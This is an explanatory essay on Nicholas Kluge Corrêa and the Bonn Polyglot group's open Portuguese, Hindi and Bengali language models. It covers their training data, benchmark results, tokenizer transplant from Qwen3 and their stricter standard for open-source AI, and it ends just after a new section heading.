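# Nicholas Kluge Corrêa's case for open models and AI development in low-resource languages

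## Who Corrêa is and what he has released

Nicholas Kluge Corrêa is a Brazilian philosopher and machine-learning researcher at the University of Bonn. He trains language models for languages that AI serves badly, to close the gap between them and English. He wants anyone who trains such a model to release everything another team would need to rebuild it: the model, the training text, the code, the settings and the tests.

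He and his co-authors call these languages "low-resource", meaning that they have little usable text, few tools and few benchmarks (standard tests) for training and testing AI, however many people speak them. They count Portuguese, which has over 250 million speakers, as low-resource, along with Hindi and Bengali. In the University of Bonn's *AI Chatbots for All Languages* (2025), an interview with him and three colleagues, Corrêa says ChatGPT works far better in English because there is so much more good English text to train on.

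Corrêa came to model building through AI ethics, after first studying other fields. His *Curriculum vitae* lists a degree in health sciences (2014) and a master's in electrical engineering (2017), both from the Pontifical Catholic University of Rio Grande do Sul (PUCRS) in Porto Alegre. In 2021 he founded a chapter of the AI Robotics Ethics Society there, a non-profit that works on research and policy. While still a doctoral student, he wrote the proposal that won about three million reais (roughly 500,000 euros) for a larger Brazilian network, RAIES (the Network for Ethical and Safe Artificial Intelligence). In *TeenyTinyLlama*, Corrêa, Falk and colleagues (2024) name RAIES as the funder of the small Portuguese models they released that January.

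By then he was in Germany, having arrived in Bonn as a research scholar in October 2023. In 2024 he completed a doctorate in philosophy that PUCRS and Bonn awarded jointly. His thesis, *Dynamic Normativity* (2024), is about value alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to follow human goals and values. Since February 2024 he has been a postdoctoral researcher at Bonn's Center for Science and Thought, where he also works on a project to develop certification methods for trustworthy AI. *Tucano 2 Cool* (Corrêa, Sen and colleagues, 2026) also lists him, as of March 2026, at the Bonn-Aachen International Center for Information Technology and the Lamarr Institute for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence.

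Corrêa develops the language models with a group, and most of them come from Polyglot, a project at Bonn that he started with Aniket Sen, a physicist from India with experience in high-performance computing. (The research organisation EleutherAI has an unrelated project of the same name.) The group also includes Shiza Fatimah, a computer scientist from India, and Sophia Falk, a German resource economist who studies the sustainability of AI. Because of Falk, the group's papers account for electricity and carbon. The four met through the university's International Club, and all of them co-wrote the earlier TeenyTinyLlama paper with Nythamar de Oliveira of PUCRS. The German federal research ministry and the science ministry of North Rhine-Westphalia fund Polyglot through a University of Bonn programme on sustainability. The project runs on the university's supercomputer, Marvin, and Sen told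 the interviewer that it would not have been possible without that machine.

### How a language model is made

A language model predicts what comes next in a text. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a separate program called the tokenizer splits the text into them. The tokenizer has a fixed vocabulary, which its makers derive from a sample of text. If the sample was mostly English, the tokenizer splits Portuguese words into more and smaller pieces. Corrêa and colleagues measured this on 7,400 words. The TeenyTinyLlama tokenizer, built on Brazilian Portuguese, needed 9,937 tokens. The tokenizer of Sabiá-7B, a Brazilian model that had kept the vocabulary of Meta's mainly English Llama, needed 14,813, or about two tokens per word. Each extra token adds computation, both in training and every time someone uses the model.

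The model consists of parameters, hundreds of millions or billions of numbers that determine its predictions. They start out random. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the training program feeds in text, compares the model's prediction with the token that came next, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. It repeats this over billions of tokens. Nobody has to label the text, since the next token is the answer, but pretraining requires a great deal of it.

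How much is a question with a rough formula. Hoffmann and colleagues, whose 2022 "Chinchilla" scaling laws guided the first Portuguese models, fitted this equation to 400 training runs:

L(N, D) = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

Here L is the model's prediction error, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are fitted constants. A bigger model shrinks the first term and more text shrinks the second, but neither can reduce the error below E. For a given amount of computing, the best ratio is about 20 tokens per parameter. A model with 460 million parameters should therefore be trained on about nine billion tokens, and one with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion. A team that runs out of text can train on the same text again. Corrêa and his co-authors rely on a 2023 result by Muennighoff and colleagues, who found that up to four passes work almost as well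 as fresh text and that later passes help less and less.

A cheaper route is to take a model that somebody else has pretrained and train it further on text in the target language. In *Tucano*, Corrêa, Sen and colleagues (2024) reserved "pretraining" for networks that start from random parameters and counted every reuse of an existing model as "fine-tuning". They did so partly because reuse makes results hard to trace. If a model has had ten trillion tokens from its first developer and one billion from its second, it is hard to tell whose training deserves credit for a good score. In their 2026 work they call the large-scale version of reuse "continual pretraining", which is now the usual term. A model pretrained from scratch in its target language is called a native model.

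A newly pretrained model only continues text, so developers post-train it to answer questions. They first train it on examples of instructions with good responses, then on pairs of responses to the same request, one better than the other, so that it learns to favour the better kind. For the Tucano 2 models of 2026, the group assembled about four million instruction examples, covering twelve types of task including coding and mathematics, and about 28,000 response pairs.

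### The releases

Corrêa's own model work began with post-training. On his home page, where he goes by Nicholas Kluge, he describes Aira as a series of chatbots he developed as part of his doctoral thesis, using instruction examples and preference pairs. Aira was an exercise in alignment, and AI development in low-resource languages became his main focus with the next release.

The group released TeenyTinyLlama, a pair of native Brazilian Portuguese models with 160 and 460 million parameters, on 30 January 2024 under a licence that allows free use and modification. It trained them on a single graphics processor with a budget of 500 US dollars, using 6.2 billion tokens of text combined from public datasets. About 40 per cent of that text was instructions and responses, many of them translated from English. The group says no open text-generation model had previously been pretrained solely on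 Brazilian Portuguese.

In November 2024 the same four Bonn researchers published a preprint on GigaVerbo, a Portuguese text collection of about 200 billion tokens, and Tucano, a series of four native models with between 160 million and 2.4 billion parameters. The journal *Patterns* published the peer-reviewed version in July 2025. GigaVerbo, too, combines existing public collections, 17 in this case, with duplicates removed. The group had OpenAI's GPT-4o score 110,000 samples for quality, then trained a small classifier on the scores to filter the text. Filtering left about 129 billion tokens. The largest Tucano was trained on four passes through this text, or 515 billion tokens. That is about 210 tokens per parameter, far above the Chinchilla ratio that had set the size of its predecessors.

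Corrêa describes GigaVerbo as the largest Portuguese text dataset at the time of its publication. Deutsche Welle, Germany's international broadcaster, headlined its report of 29 November 2024 "Cientistas criam maior banco de dados em português para IA" (scientists create the largest Portuguese database for AI). *PoETa v2* (2025), a Portuguese benchmark paper by outside researchers, calls Tucano the largest Portuguese-only models trained entirely from scratch. Tucano is the largest by amount of training text, but Glória, a European Portuguese model, has slightly more parameters (2.7 billion, according to the same paper), though it had only 35.5 billion tokens to train on.

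In January 2025, the group released ViTucano, a pair of Portuguese assistants that take images as well as text, along with the datasets it used to train them.

More than a year later, on 5 March 2026, Polyglot released its next batch of models: Tucano 2 for Portuguese, LilMoo for Hindi and LilTii for Bengali. Sen's and Fatimah's backgrounds had suggested the two new languages. Tucano 2 comes with a new version of GigaVerbo of about 320 billion tokens, plus 9.3 billion tokens that other language models generated to fill gaps in the web data. The Tucano 2 family has ten language models with roughly 0.5 to 3.7 billion parameters. Four are base models, three follow instructions and three write out their reasoning in Portuguese before answering.

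Only one of the ten models, the base model with about 670 million parameters, is native. The group built the other nine from Qwen3, a multilingual family by the Chinese company Alibaba, by fitting them with its own tokenizer and training them further on Portuguese. The group explains in *Building Tucano 2* (2026), its blog post on the release, that training the larger models from scratch would have cost too much. This is a change of practice for the group, which argued in 2024 for creating foundations over repurposing them.

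LilMoo is a pair of compact models. *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (2026), the paper on them, compares a version trained on Hindi alone with one also trained on selected English text. LilTii, which has 0.6 billion parameters, has a blog post but no paper, so there is less to check it against.

The University of Bonn's *Researchers develop a ChatGPT for Portuguese* (2026) reports that the project has released 28 models and more than 20 datasets. That count includes tools as well as chatbots. With Tucano 2 alone, the group published six auxiliary models that grade text for educational value, toxicity or the quality of its instructions. In the week after the release, Polyglot held a four-day workshop in Bonn to teach participants from other countries to build language technology for their own communities. The latest entry in the project's list of releases is from March 2026.

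### Where he makes the argument

Corrêa has written policy texts about regulation. His home page lists among his publications technical notes by researchers at the ethics society in Porto Alegre on Brazil's AI bills and on facial recognition in public safety. But his case for open models in neglected languages appears mostly in the material published with a release: the opening and closing pages of the papers, the model cards (the documentation that accompanies a downloadable model), project pages and blog posts. He argues for such models largely by building them and reporting how the work went.

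This affects how far a given sentence can be relied on. The most careful versions of his case are in the papers, which include definitions and citations. The longest is in the 2024 Tucano preprint, which surveys Portuguese models since 2020 and then asks whether speakers of low-resource languages should forever "wait and recycle" what others build behind closed doors. Project pages are closer to advertising. The one for *TeenyTinyLlama* recommends the "tiny-but-mighty" models to anyone curious about AI "beyond the English-centric world". University publicity makes stronger claims than the researchers do. The Bonn notice says GigaVerbo has closed the gap between Portuguese and English, whereas Corrêa and his co-authors wrote in the same month that keeping up with the best multilingual models had become harder.

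Corrêa speaks for himself in interviews and talks. The Bonn interview of October 2025 is the fullest in English. He made at least two appearances in Portuguese the same year. *Desenvolvendo o Gigaverbo, o maior banco de dados em português para IA* covers the making of GigaVerbo, and *IA, ética e soberania em código aberto* ("AI, ethics and sovereignty in open source") covers ethics and politics. In his summary of the second talk, he calls for "more open, locally grounded innovation" in Brazil.

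Authorship matters most for the word "sovereignty." The 2024 preprint, which has four authors, treats technological sovereignty as a reason to fund new foundation models, and in August 2025 Corrêa used the word in the title of a solo talk. Seven months later, the team rejected it in a blog post on Tucano 2: "This is not about 'sovereignty'. This is about openness and collaboration." The post doesn't show whether he had changed his mind or the group had settled on wording that all its members could accept.

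## The case for building models for particular languages

The term "low-resource" can describe a language with little text, or a place or team with little money or computing power, whatever the language. The remedies differ, since the language needs better text collections and the team needs access to machines. Corrêa's group often treats the two as one problem. In *Raising Bars, Not Parameters*, the Polyglot team suggests broadening "low-resource language" to include weak infrastructure, missing expertise and lack of funding. But the two shortages don't always occur together. Portuguese is short of text, for example, but the team working on it at Bonn is in a place with a supercomputer.

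### How much text there is

The group now has 320 billion tokens of text for Portuguese. In the University of Bonn interview, Fatimah said it has 80 billion for Hindi and 20 billion for Bengali, its two newer languages. English collections can reach about ten trillion tokens, according to the *Patterns* paper on Tucano by Corrêa and colleagues. That is roughly 30 times the Portuguese collection, 125 times the Hindi and 500 times the Bengali.

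The number of speakers explains little of this. Hindi is the third most spoken language, yet the group found a quarter as much text for it as for Portuguese. Sen attributes the gap to Brazilians' heavy use of the internet, where they write in Portuguese. In India, as in other post-colonial countries, people often mix local languages such as Hindi or Bengali with English online, and academics tend to write in English, so much of the text that would be most useful for training is never written in the local language.

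Portuguese is a borderline case. At the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, 320 billion tokens of Portuguese would be enough for a model with 16 billion parameters, while 20 billion tokens of Bengali would be enough for one with 1 billion. The supply of good Portuguese text is smaller, though. In the Tucano 2 paper, Corrêa and colleagues class only about 119 billion of their Portuguese tokens as educational. They trained otherwise identical models on 46 billion tokens each from different parts of the collection. On a test of school science questions, the model trained on educational text scored 32.8 per cent, while the one trained on the rest of the web text scored 25.6 per cent, about what guessing would give. Even Bengali has a lot of text compared with most of the world's 7,000 or so languages, so success with these three is weak evidence of what is possible for the others.

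### The argument and its premises

The argument for native models has three premises:

1. Languages differ so much in text and computing power that AI serves some of them far worse than others.
2. A native model with enough text can match or beat a multilingual model in its own language.
3. A team that adapts somebody else's model takes on that model's running costs, licence and tokenizer.

From these, Corrêa and colleagues concluded in the TeenyTinyLlama paper that low-resource languages need monolingual foundations of their own.

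The inequality is easy to see in small models. Fatimah and colleagues had several models continue the Bengali for "The capital of Bangladesh is" in *LilTii*, a 2026 post on Hugging Face, where the group shares its models. Qwen2.5-0.5B, one of Alibaba's small multilingual models, produced repetitive nonsense, and Qwen3-0.6B produced an invented name. Both versions of LilTii correctly completed the sentence with Dhaka, but the one trained only on Bengali then incorrectly gave the city about the same land area as the whole country.

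These models are tiny, and the group's main comparisons stop at about seven billion parameters, so the results don't measure how badly the largest commercial systems, which most people use, serve Portuguese or Bengali.

### What a borrowed model costs

The tokenizer is the easiest of the inherited disadvantages to measure. In the 7,400-word test, TeenyTinyLlama's tokenizer uses 1.34 tokens per word and Sabiá-7B's uses 2.00. TeenyTinyLlama can take in 2,048 tokens at a time, which is about 1,525 words with its own tokenizer and would be about 1,023 with Sabiá-7B's. Corrêa and colleagues call the difference a 66 per cent improvement, but that figure doesn't follow from these counts. Their tokenizer needs 33 per cent fewer tokens than Sabiá-7B's, or equivalently, Sabiá-7B's needs 49 per cent more.

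The number of extra tokens a multilingual tokenizer uses varies a good deal by language. In Portuguese, Qwen3's tokenizer uses 1.93 tokens per word and the Tucano 2 tokenizer uses 1.51. The group estimates that this reduction would cut the computing in a large training run by about 30 per cent. On the Bengali team's test, Qwen2.5 used 4.10 tokens per word, about two and a half times LilTii's 1.66.

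The licence and the computing resources needed to run a model depend on which model a team picks. Sabiá-7B came with Meta's Llama 2 licence, which is more restrictive than the Apache 2.0 licence the Bonn group uses. It also has seven billion parameters, whereas a compressed version of the larger TeenyTinyLlama model fits in 340 megabytes of memory. But the group's own survey of earlier work includes Cabrita, a Portuguese model from 2023 that adapts a three-billion-parameter English model, has a modified tokenizer and carries the Apache licence. So by 2024 a careful team could avoid the licence problem and reduce the tokenizer problem without starting from scratch.

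### Native models against multilingual ones

The group's early evidence was thin. The larger TeenyTinyLlama averaged 33.01 across four standard tests, against 32.13 for Bloom-560m, a multilingual model of similar size. The lead is under one point, and three of the tests are multiple-choice, where random guessing would score 25. The developers also lacked the resources to run every comparison model on the Portuguese versions of the tests, so they took some scores from the English versions. TeenyTinyLlama did clearly better on science questions (29.40 to 24.74) but worse on choosing a sensible continuation for a passage (33.00 to 37.15). The developers suspect that the many instructions and question-answer pairs in their training text helped.

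Tucano was a better test of the premise. The group had found that scores on many Portuguese benchmarks don't rise as a model trains, so Corrêa and colleagues based their main comparison on four where they do. The largest Tucano, with 2.4 billion parameters, averaged 43.58, compared with 42.95 for Meta's Llama-3.2-1B and 40.37 for Bloom-1b7. The 1.1-billion-parameter Tucano, the closest in size to Llama-3.2-1B, scored slightly lower than it, at 41.55. Llama-3.2-3B was far ahead at 52.00, although the largest Tucano narrowly beat it on CALAME-PT, a test written in Portuguese that requires the model to supply the last word of a passage.

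It is therefore fair to say that Tucano matched Llama models of similar size and beat older ones. That is still notable, because Meta had trained Llama-3.2-1B on nine trillion tokens, while the largest Tucano model was trained on 515 billion.

The chat versions did less well than the paper's wording suggests. On 805 translated requests, judged by GPT-4 Turbo with a correction for length, the larger Tucano assistant won 13 per cent of comparisons with answers from an old OpenAI model, while Llama-3.2-3B's assistant won 21 per cent. Tucano's huge lead over Sabiá-7B on this test means little, because Sabiá-7B had been pretrained further but not trained as an assistant.

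The Polyglot team reports that LilMoo consistently beats Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen3-0.6B in Hindi. Each LilMoo model was trained on under 400 billion tokens, about a hundredth of the 36 trillion Alibaba used for Qwen3.

In Bengali, LilTii beat Qwen3-0.6B's base model, but both scored close to guessing. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, LilTii averaged 9.63 over nine tests and the Qwen model 8.07. LilTii did better on everyday reasoning and worse on tests of knowledge, including the Bengali one. That version of LilTii was also trained on more English than Bengali, about 135 billion tokens to 95 billion. The version trained only on Bengali, for less than half as long, scored 5.82, below both of the small Qwen base models. These results support building a model for Bengali, but they are poor evidence for training one on Bengali alone.

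Fatimah and colleagues point out that Qwen3-0.6B took about 156 times as much computing as LilTii, enough to train 156 such small models. But Qwen3 covers 119 languages, and its computing, divided evenly among them, comes to slightly more per language than LilTii used. Training a separate model therefore saves a lot of computing for a team that wants only Bengali, but little for one that wants to serve all 119 languages. In any case, most languages don't have 20 billion tokens to train on.

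Better evidence for building models for small languages comes from outside the group. The post on Hugging Face cites Goldfish, a 2024 project that trained separate models for 350 languages, each with at most 125 million parameters. The Goldfish models predicted text better than much larger multilingual models in 98 of the 204 languages tested.

### The turn to Qwen3

The group adapted Qwen3 for most of Tucano 2 partly because of cost. In the paper, Corrêa and colleagues also give competition as a reason, writing that the first Tucano models had matched or beaten multilingual models of their size, but that keeping up with models such as Qwen3 had become "increasingly challenging". They tested the one native model and the adapted ones on the same benchmarks, so the paper offers the clearest evidence on what native training can and can't do.

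They split their benchmarks into two sets. The Easy Set covers tasks on which small models improve early in training, such as finishing a passage or choosing a sensible continuation. The Hard Set consists of reading comprehension and exams, including Brazil's university entrance exam and its bar exam. A score of 0 again means that a model does no better than guessing.

| Base model | How its makers built it | Easy Set | Hard Set | Average |
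|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tucano2-0.6B | native | 40.28 | 0.99 | 20.64 |
| Tucano2-qwen-0.5B | adapted from Qwen3 | 39.93 | 30.79 | 35.36 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | multilingual | 26.41 | 32.38 | 29.40 |
| Tucano2-qwen-3.7B | adapted from Qwen3 | 57.41 | 61.00 | 59.21 |
| Qwen3-4B | multilingual | 52.52 | 63.20 | 57.86 |

The native Tucano 2 model handles Portuguese text much better than Qwen3-0.6B does, but it has almost none of the knowledge that exams test. The group attributes this to the amount of training. When it tested successive versions of a three-billion-parameter model, the hard tests gave no useful signal until the model had trained on at least 660 billion tokens, and the native Tucano 2 trained on only 408 billion. Four passes over the whole Portuguese collection would exceed that threshold, so the obstacle is partly the cost of computing and partly the shortage of good Portuguese text.

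Adapting Qwen3 took two steps. The group first replaced the tokenizer. Qwen3's has about 151,000 tokens, many of them useless for Portuguese, and the group's own has about 49,000. A model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for every token it knows, so a new token would normally start with no meaning. The transplant works out an embedding from tokens that both vocabularies share:

1. Take a donor model that already uses the new tokenizer, and look up its embedding for the new token.
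2. Approximate that embedding as a weighted sum of the donor's embeddings for a few shared tokens.
3. Apply the same weights to Qwen3's embeddings for those shared tokens. The result is the new token's embedding in Qwen3.

If a new token t has the embedding e(t) ≈ c₁e(s₁) + … + cₖe(sₖ) in the donor, where the s's are shared tokens and the c's are weights, the transplant sets e′(t) = c₁e′(s₁) + … + cₖe′(sₖ) in Qwen3. This needs no training, and it works because different models arrange their shared tokens in roughly similar ways. The transplant removed about 68 per cent of the embedding parameters, so Qwen3-4B became a 3.7-billion-parameter Tucano.

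After the transplant, the models kept much of their exam performance but got worse at plain Portuguese. The group then trained them on 50 to 100 billion tokens of Portuguese, less than 0.3 per cent of what Alibaba had used, which made them better at plain Portuguese than before the transplant. All three adapted models still score slightly below their Qwen3 originals on the Hard Set. Their exam knowledge came from Alibaba's training, and the Portuguese training improved how they handle the language. Curió-7B, which another team adapted from Llama 2, fits this pattern. It scores 58.97 on the Easy Set, better than any Tucano, but only 26.60 on the Hard Set.

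The results for finished assistants are less favorable to Tucano. Tucano2-qwen-3.7B-Instruct beats Qwen3-4B on knowledge and reasoning, 56.22 to 42.33, but loses badly on following instructions, 41.67 to 79.33, and on coding, 47.56 to 86.59. Tucano still has the higher overall average in the paper, 53.64 to 51.36, because seven of the nine tests measure knowledge and reasoning. If the three abilities were weighted equally, Qwen3-4B would lead by about 69 to 48.

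Part of the knowledge lead may also have little to do with Portuguese. Qwen3-4B's base model scored 63.20 on five of the same seven tests, so Alibaba's post-training, or the way the finished assistant answers test questions, may have lowered the assistant's score. The group attributes Tucano's weaknesses to its instruction data, which contain little code and nothing aimed at the instruction-following test.

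The Tucano 2 reasoning models also work through a problem entirely in Portuguese, so a Portuguese speaker can follow the steps. The averages above don't measure this gain. When the group tried to generate reasoning in Portuguese with Qwen3, the model often slipped into English or switched language halfway.

### What is left of the premises

These results only partly support the claim that a native model can match a multilingual one. At about 0.7 billion parameters, the group's native models handle their languages better than Qwen models of similar size but acquire less knowledge. Working within its budget, the group has not closed that gap even with 320 billion tokens of Portuguese. Even the native Tucano 2 depends on Alibaba, whose Qwen2.5 models graded its web text and wrote its synthetic text.

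The objection to building on other developers' models is much weaker now, because Qwen3's base models come in small sizes under the Apache licence and the group can replace their tokenizer with a transplant. But Alibaba has not disclosed the training data, which limits how far the adapted Tucanos can count as fully open, and the group can still adapt only what Alibaba decides to release.

The team still holds its older view. In the LilMoo paper, also from March 2026, it calls continual pretraining useful but "not a substitute for open, transparent, and reproducible pretraining practices". As in 2024, its reason is that reuse makes results hard to trace. That is a good reason for some researchers to keep training native models, but a weaker one for a school or company in Brazil to use them. For schools and companies, the group's most useful products are probably the Portuguese text, the tokenizer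 and the tests, which improve a model however a team builds it.

### Who can do this work

Native training also teaches people how to build models. In the TeenyTinyLlama paper, Corrêa and his co-authors hoped that models in other languages would open research on AI, including its ethics and alignment, to people who don't speak English. Polyglot's stated aim is for speakers of these languages to be able to shape the technology as well as use it, which a better multilingual model from Alibaba would not achieve.

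The cost of this work affects how many other groups can do it. The University of Bonn says Polyglot produced its models "with a budget of just €10,000", but that figure seems to exclude computing and salaries. The group had free use of Marvin, which has 128 Nvidia A100 chips and 192 of the cheaper A40s. Generating the synthetic Portuguese text alone took about 48,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one chip) on A40s. Even at 50 cents an hour, that would cost 24,000 dollars, about twice the stated budget. Other grants paid for Corrêa's and Sen's posts at the time of the *Patterns* paper.

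The first Tucano paper has a similar problem. It reports training totals of about 5,900 GPU-hours and 5,990 dollars, but the running times and chip counts it lists come to about 18,600 GPU-hours, or some 20,000 dollars at its assumed hourly rate.

A single small model is much cheaper. The better LilTii took 1,712 GPU-hours, or nine days on eight A100s. At the group's assumed rate of $1.10 per GPU-hour, that is about $1,900. A university department without a supercomputer could rent that much computing time, though it would also have to pay for preparing the text and for trial runs. Sen acknowledged his team's advantage, saying that "not every university has such infrastructure."

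The March 2026 workshop was meant to spread the skills beyond Bonn, though Corrêa had first described it as training for the university's own researchers. A four-day workshop can teach people how to train a model, and the group's published code saves newcomers months of work. Participants still need computing hardware, however, so the main measure of the workshop's success is whether they train models after returning home.

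Tucano 2 came from a German university and was built with German public money, but institutions in Portuguese-speaking countries are now building Portuguese models too. Portugal's Amália appeared in July 2026, and Lumi, from Brazil's Federal University of Goiás, in October 2026. Both came out after the Tucano 2 paper, so the paper's claim that Tucano 2 has the best Portuguese results for its size has not yet been tested against them.

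## What Corrêa means by open, and why he argues for it

Qwen3 is not open-source by the definition Corrêa's group uses, because Alibaba has not disclosed its training data. Corrêa and his co-authors surveyed Portuguese models from 2020 to 2024 in the Tucano paper and from 2025 in the Tucano 2 paper. Their surveys show how much developers differ in what they release.

### Degrees of openness

Sabiá-2 and Sabiá-3, two Brazilian models from 2024, are available only through a paid interface where customers send text and get text back. The developers haven't said how large the models are, and their reports contain only the results of in-house tests.

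Other models come with conditions. Anyone can download Sabiá-7B, but only under Meta's Llama 2 licence, and the licence on Glória's training text limits the model to research use. Amadeus-Verbo, a Brazilian family with up to 72 billion parameters, is free to download, but its developers haven't disclosed what Portuguese text they trained it on.

In the Tucano paper, Corrêa and colleagues checked whether 15 Portuguese projects had released their model, training data, code and training logs.

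| What the developers released | Portuguese models |
|---|---|
| Model, data, code and logs | Tucano, TeenyTinyLlama, GPorTuguese-2 |
| Model, data and code | PTT5 |
| Model and data | RoBERTaLexPT, Albertina, BERTimbau, DeBERTinha, Gervásio |
| Model only | PTT5-v2, BERTabaporu, Glória, Sabiá |
| None of these | Sabiá-2, Sabiá-3 |

Only three projects released everything, and two of those were the group's own. Eleven of the 15 had published no code.

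The survey table has no column for licences, which are separate from disclosure. Glória gets credit for releasing its model even though companies can't use it. Jurema-7B, a 2025 model for Brazilian law, carries the permissive Apache licence, but its developers have published no paper describing how they trained it.

In the Tucano 2 paper, Corrêa and colleagues distinguish "open-weight" from "open-source" models. The public can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model. They call a model open-source only if its training data, data preparation steps, training settings and evaluation methods are public too. They note that the best open-weight models, such as those from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, had come close to the leading closed ones by early 2026. Models with public training data remained rare, especially outside English. Their examples of good practice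 are OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, and SmolLM, from Hugging Face. OLMo 3 comes with its data, training recipes and checkpoints (copies of the model saved at intervals during training). SmolLM3 comes with a full account of how its developers trained it, and Portuguese is one of its six languages.

### A stricter standard than the official one

The best-known definition of open-source AI requires less. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published version 1.0 of its AI definition in October 2024. It requires that anyone be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. Developers must therefore release the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and "data information", a description of the data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent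 system. They don't have to release the training data itself, as BigDATAwire (2024) reported.

The Open Source Initiative wants developers to publish whatever training data they can legally share, but it makes an exception for the rest. Its *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* explains that hospitals can't publish patient records, and that laws that permit training on a text often forbid passing it on. The initiative argues that requiring fully public data would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche.

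Critics quoted in Techzine's *Open-source definition of AI is here, but data remains point of discussion* reply that without public data, nobody can fully reproduce a model, and transparency and security suffer. Corrêa's group also asks for public data. Jabuticaba, for example, is a commercial collection of about 139 billion tokens of Portuguese. A model trained on it could meet the initiative's standard if its developers fully described the text and said where to buy it, but it would not meet the group's.

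The two standards serve different purposes. The initiative mainly wants people to be able to modify a system, and the parameters and code give them much of what they need to do so. Corrêa's group wants researchers to be able to explain how a model came to perform as it does, which is very hard without the data.

The initiative's definition is stricter about licences than the group's list of what an open-source project must disclose. The definition rules out any limit on use, so its licence alone would disqualify Glória. The group's list doesn't mention licences, but the group releases its own models under the Apache licence.

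### The reasons for releasing everything

In the 2025 University of Bonn interview, Corrêa called Tucano "genuinely open" and said that anyone could reproduce the work because the team was hiding nothing. The TeenyTinyLlama paper gives a related, practical reason for openness. Corrêa and his colleagues ran out of money before their models stopped improving, so they documented every step to let others take the work further. They also saved each checkpoint with the state of the training program so that another team could resume training.

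"Anyone" is an overstatement. Training the largest Tucano took 860 hours on 16 A100 chips, which would cost about $15,000 at the group's assumed rate, so few people will repeat it. Many more can afford to download the model and check the group's test results, which probably provides most of the practical value of reproducibility.

The second reason also explains why the group objects to reusing models. Without full disclosure, researchers can't tell what produced a good score. In the Tucano paper, Corrêa and colleagues complained that the best Portuguese models were still adapted from models with undisclosed training data.

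Disclosure also helps critics challenge the group's own results. In the Tucano 2 paper, the group says it deliberately included many multiple-choice questions in its synthetic text, because many benchmarks use that format and earlier work had found that training on it raises scores. A sceptic can remove those questions, retrain a model and see how far its exam results fall. With Amadeus-Verbo, a sceptic couldn't find out whether the training text contained such questions.

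Third, Corrêa and colleagues argue that publishing only a finished model is wasteful, because the next team has to spend money and electricity rediscovering how to make one. The group's own records suggest that other teams save mostly by reusing data and models, and much less by avoiding failed experiments. Experiments and evaluations took only about 6 per cent of the 16,675 kilowatt-hours that went into Tucano. For Tucano 2, 14,400 of the roughly 20,700 kilowatt-hours the group tracked went into generating synthetic text, which other teams can now download for free.

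The fourth reason is legal. In the TeenyTinyLlama paper, Corrêa and colleagues objected that inherited licences such as Llama 2's prevent free use and open-source development. Meta's terms forbid, among other things, using the model's output to improve most other language models. They later chose Qwen2.5-32B to grade web text partly for the same reason, saying that its Apache licence let them publish the grades.

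Falk added in the University of Bonn interview that the team members were researchers who wanted to share knowledge, and that selling Tucano "would go against our values." This applies only to the team, since the Apache licence allows any company to build a paid product on Tucano without asking permission.

### Which tests respond to training

The group's study of its own benchmarks illustrates the first two reasons. While training the four Tucano models, the group saved a checkpoint about every 10.5 billion tokens, which gave about 16 checkpoints for the smallest model and 49 for the largest. It tested every checkpoint on 14 Portuguese benchmarks to see whether the scores rose as the model trained on more text.

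To measure this, Corrêa and colleagues used the Pearson correlation coefficient, r:

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

Here xᵢ is the number of tokens the model had been trained on at checkpoint i, yᵢ is its score there, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages over all checkpoints. The coefficient r is 1 if the scores rise in a perfectly straight line, near 0 if they show no straight-line trend, and close to −1 if they fall steadily. It measures how steady a rise is, not how large, so a model that improves by a single point can still have a high r.

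The group looked for benchmarks with r above 0.6 at every model size. Only four of the 14 qualified.

| Benchmark | 160 million | 630 million | 1.1 billion | 2.4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CALAME-PT (last word of a passage) | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| HellaSwag (sensible continuation) | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.61 |
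| ENEM (university entrance exam) | 0.10 | −0.45 | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| HateBR (offensive comments) | −0.56 | 0.65 | 0.48 | −0.36 |

Three of the four benchmarks on which scores rose reliably with training are translations from English. Of the ten benchmarks written in Portuguese, only CALAME-PT showed this pattern. Bar exam scores correlated only weakly with training (r between 0.21 and 0.34), even though the training text included over four billion tokens of legal material. On some benchmarks the models got worse with training. Differences between two small Portuguese models on ENEM or HateBR could therefore easily have been noise.

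Outsiders need the checkpoints to verify the correlations, because a correlation requires a series of scores and a finished model gives only one per benchmark. The group published 111 checkpoints along with its test logs and code. Without training a model, a reader can recompute the correlations from the logs, rerun the tests on the checkpoints, or run a benchmark that didn't exist in 2024. Most of the other projects in the survey had released only one checkpoint per model.

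In 2025, Corrêa's group suspected that the exams required specialised text that GigaVerbo lacked, and that other small models' good scores might reflect practice with the test format, or luck. The group changed its view after running nine of the Portuguese benchmarks for the Tucano 2 paper on public checkpoints of another team's model, SmolLM3, which has three billion parameters and was trained on 11.5 trillion tokens. Scores on ENEM and the bar exam rose with training, with rank correlations above 0.8. (A rank correlation measures how consistently scores rise, whether or not they rise in a straight line.) But on some benchmarks, scores rose clearly above their starting level only after between 755 billion and more than a trillion tokens, and the largest Tucano model had been trained on 515 billion.

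So the exams are usable tests for models that train long enough. SmolLM3 differs from Tucano in its data as well as its amount of training, so the retest can't show that more Portuguese web text alone would have raised Tucano's exam scores. HateBR and three other benchmarks remained very erratic on SmolLM3, which supports the group's original doubts about them. The group couldn't have run this check if Hugging Face had published only the finished model.

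### What an outsider can and cannot reproduce

The group's releases are much more complete than most, but parts of them rest on things that outsiders can't inspect.

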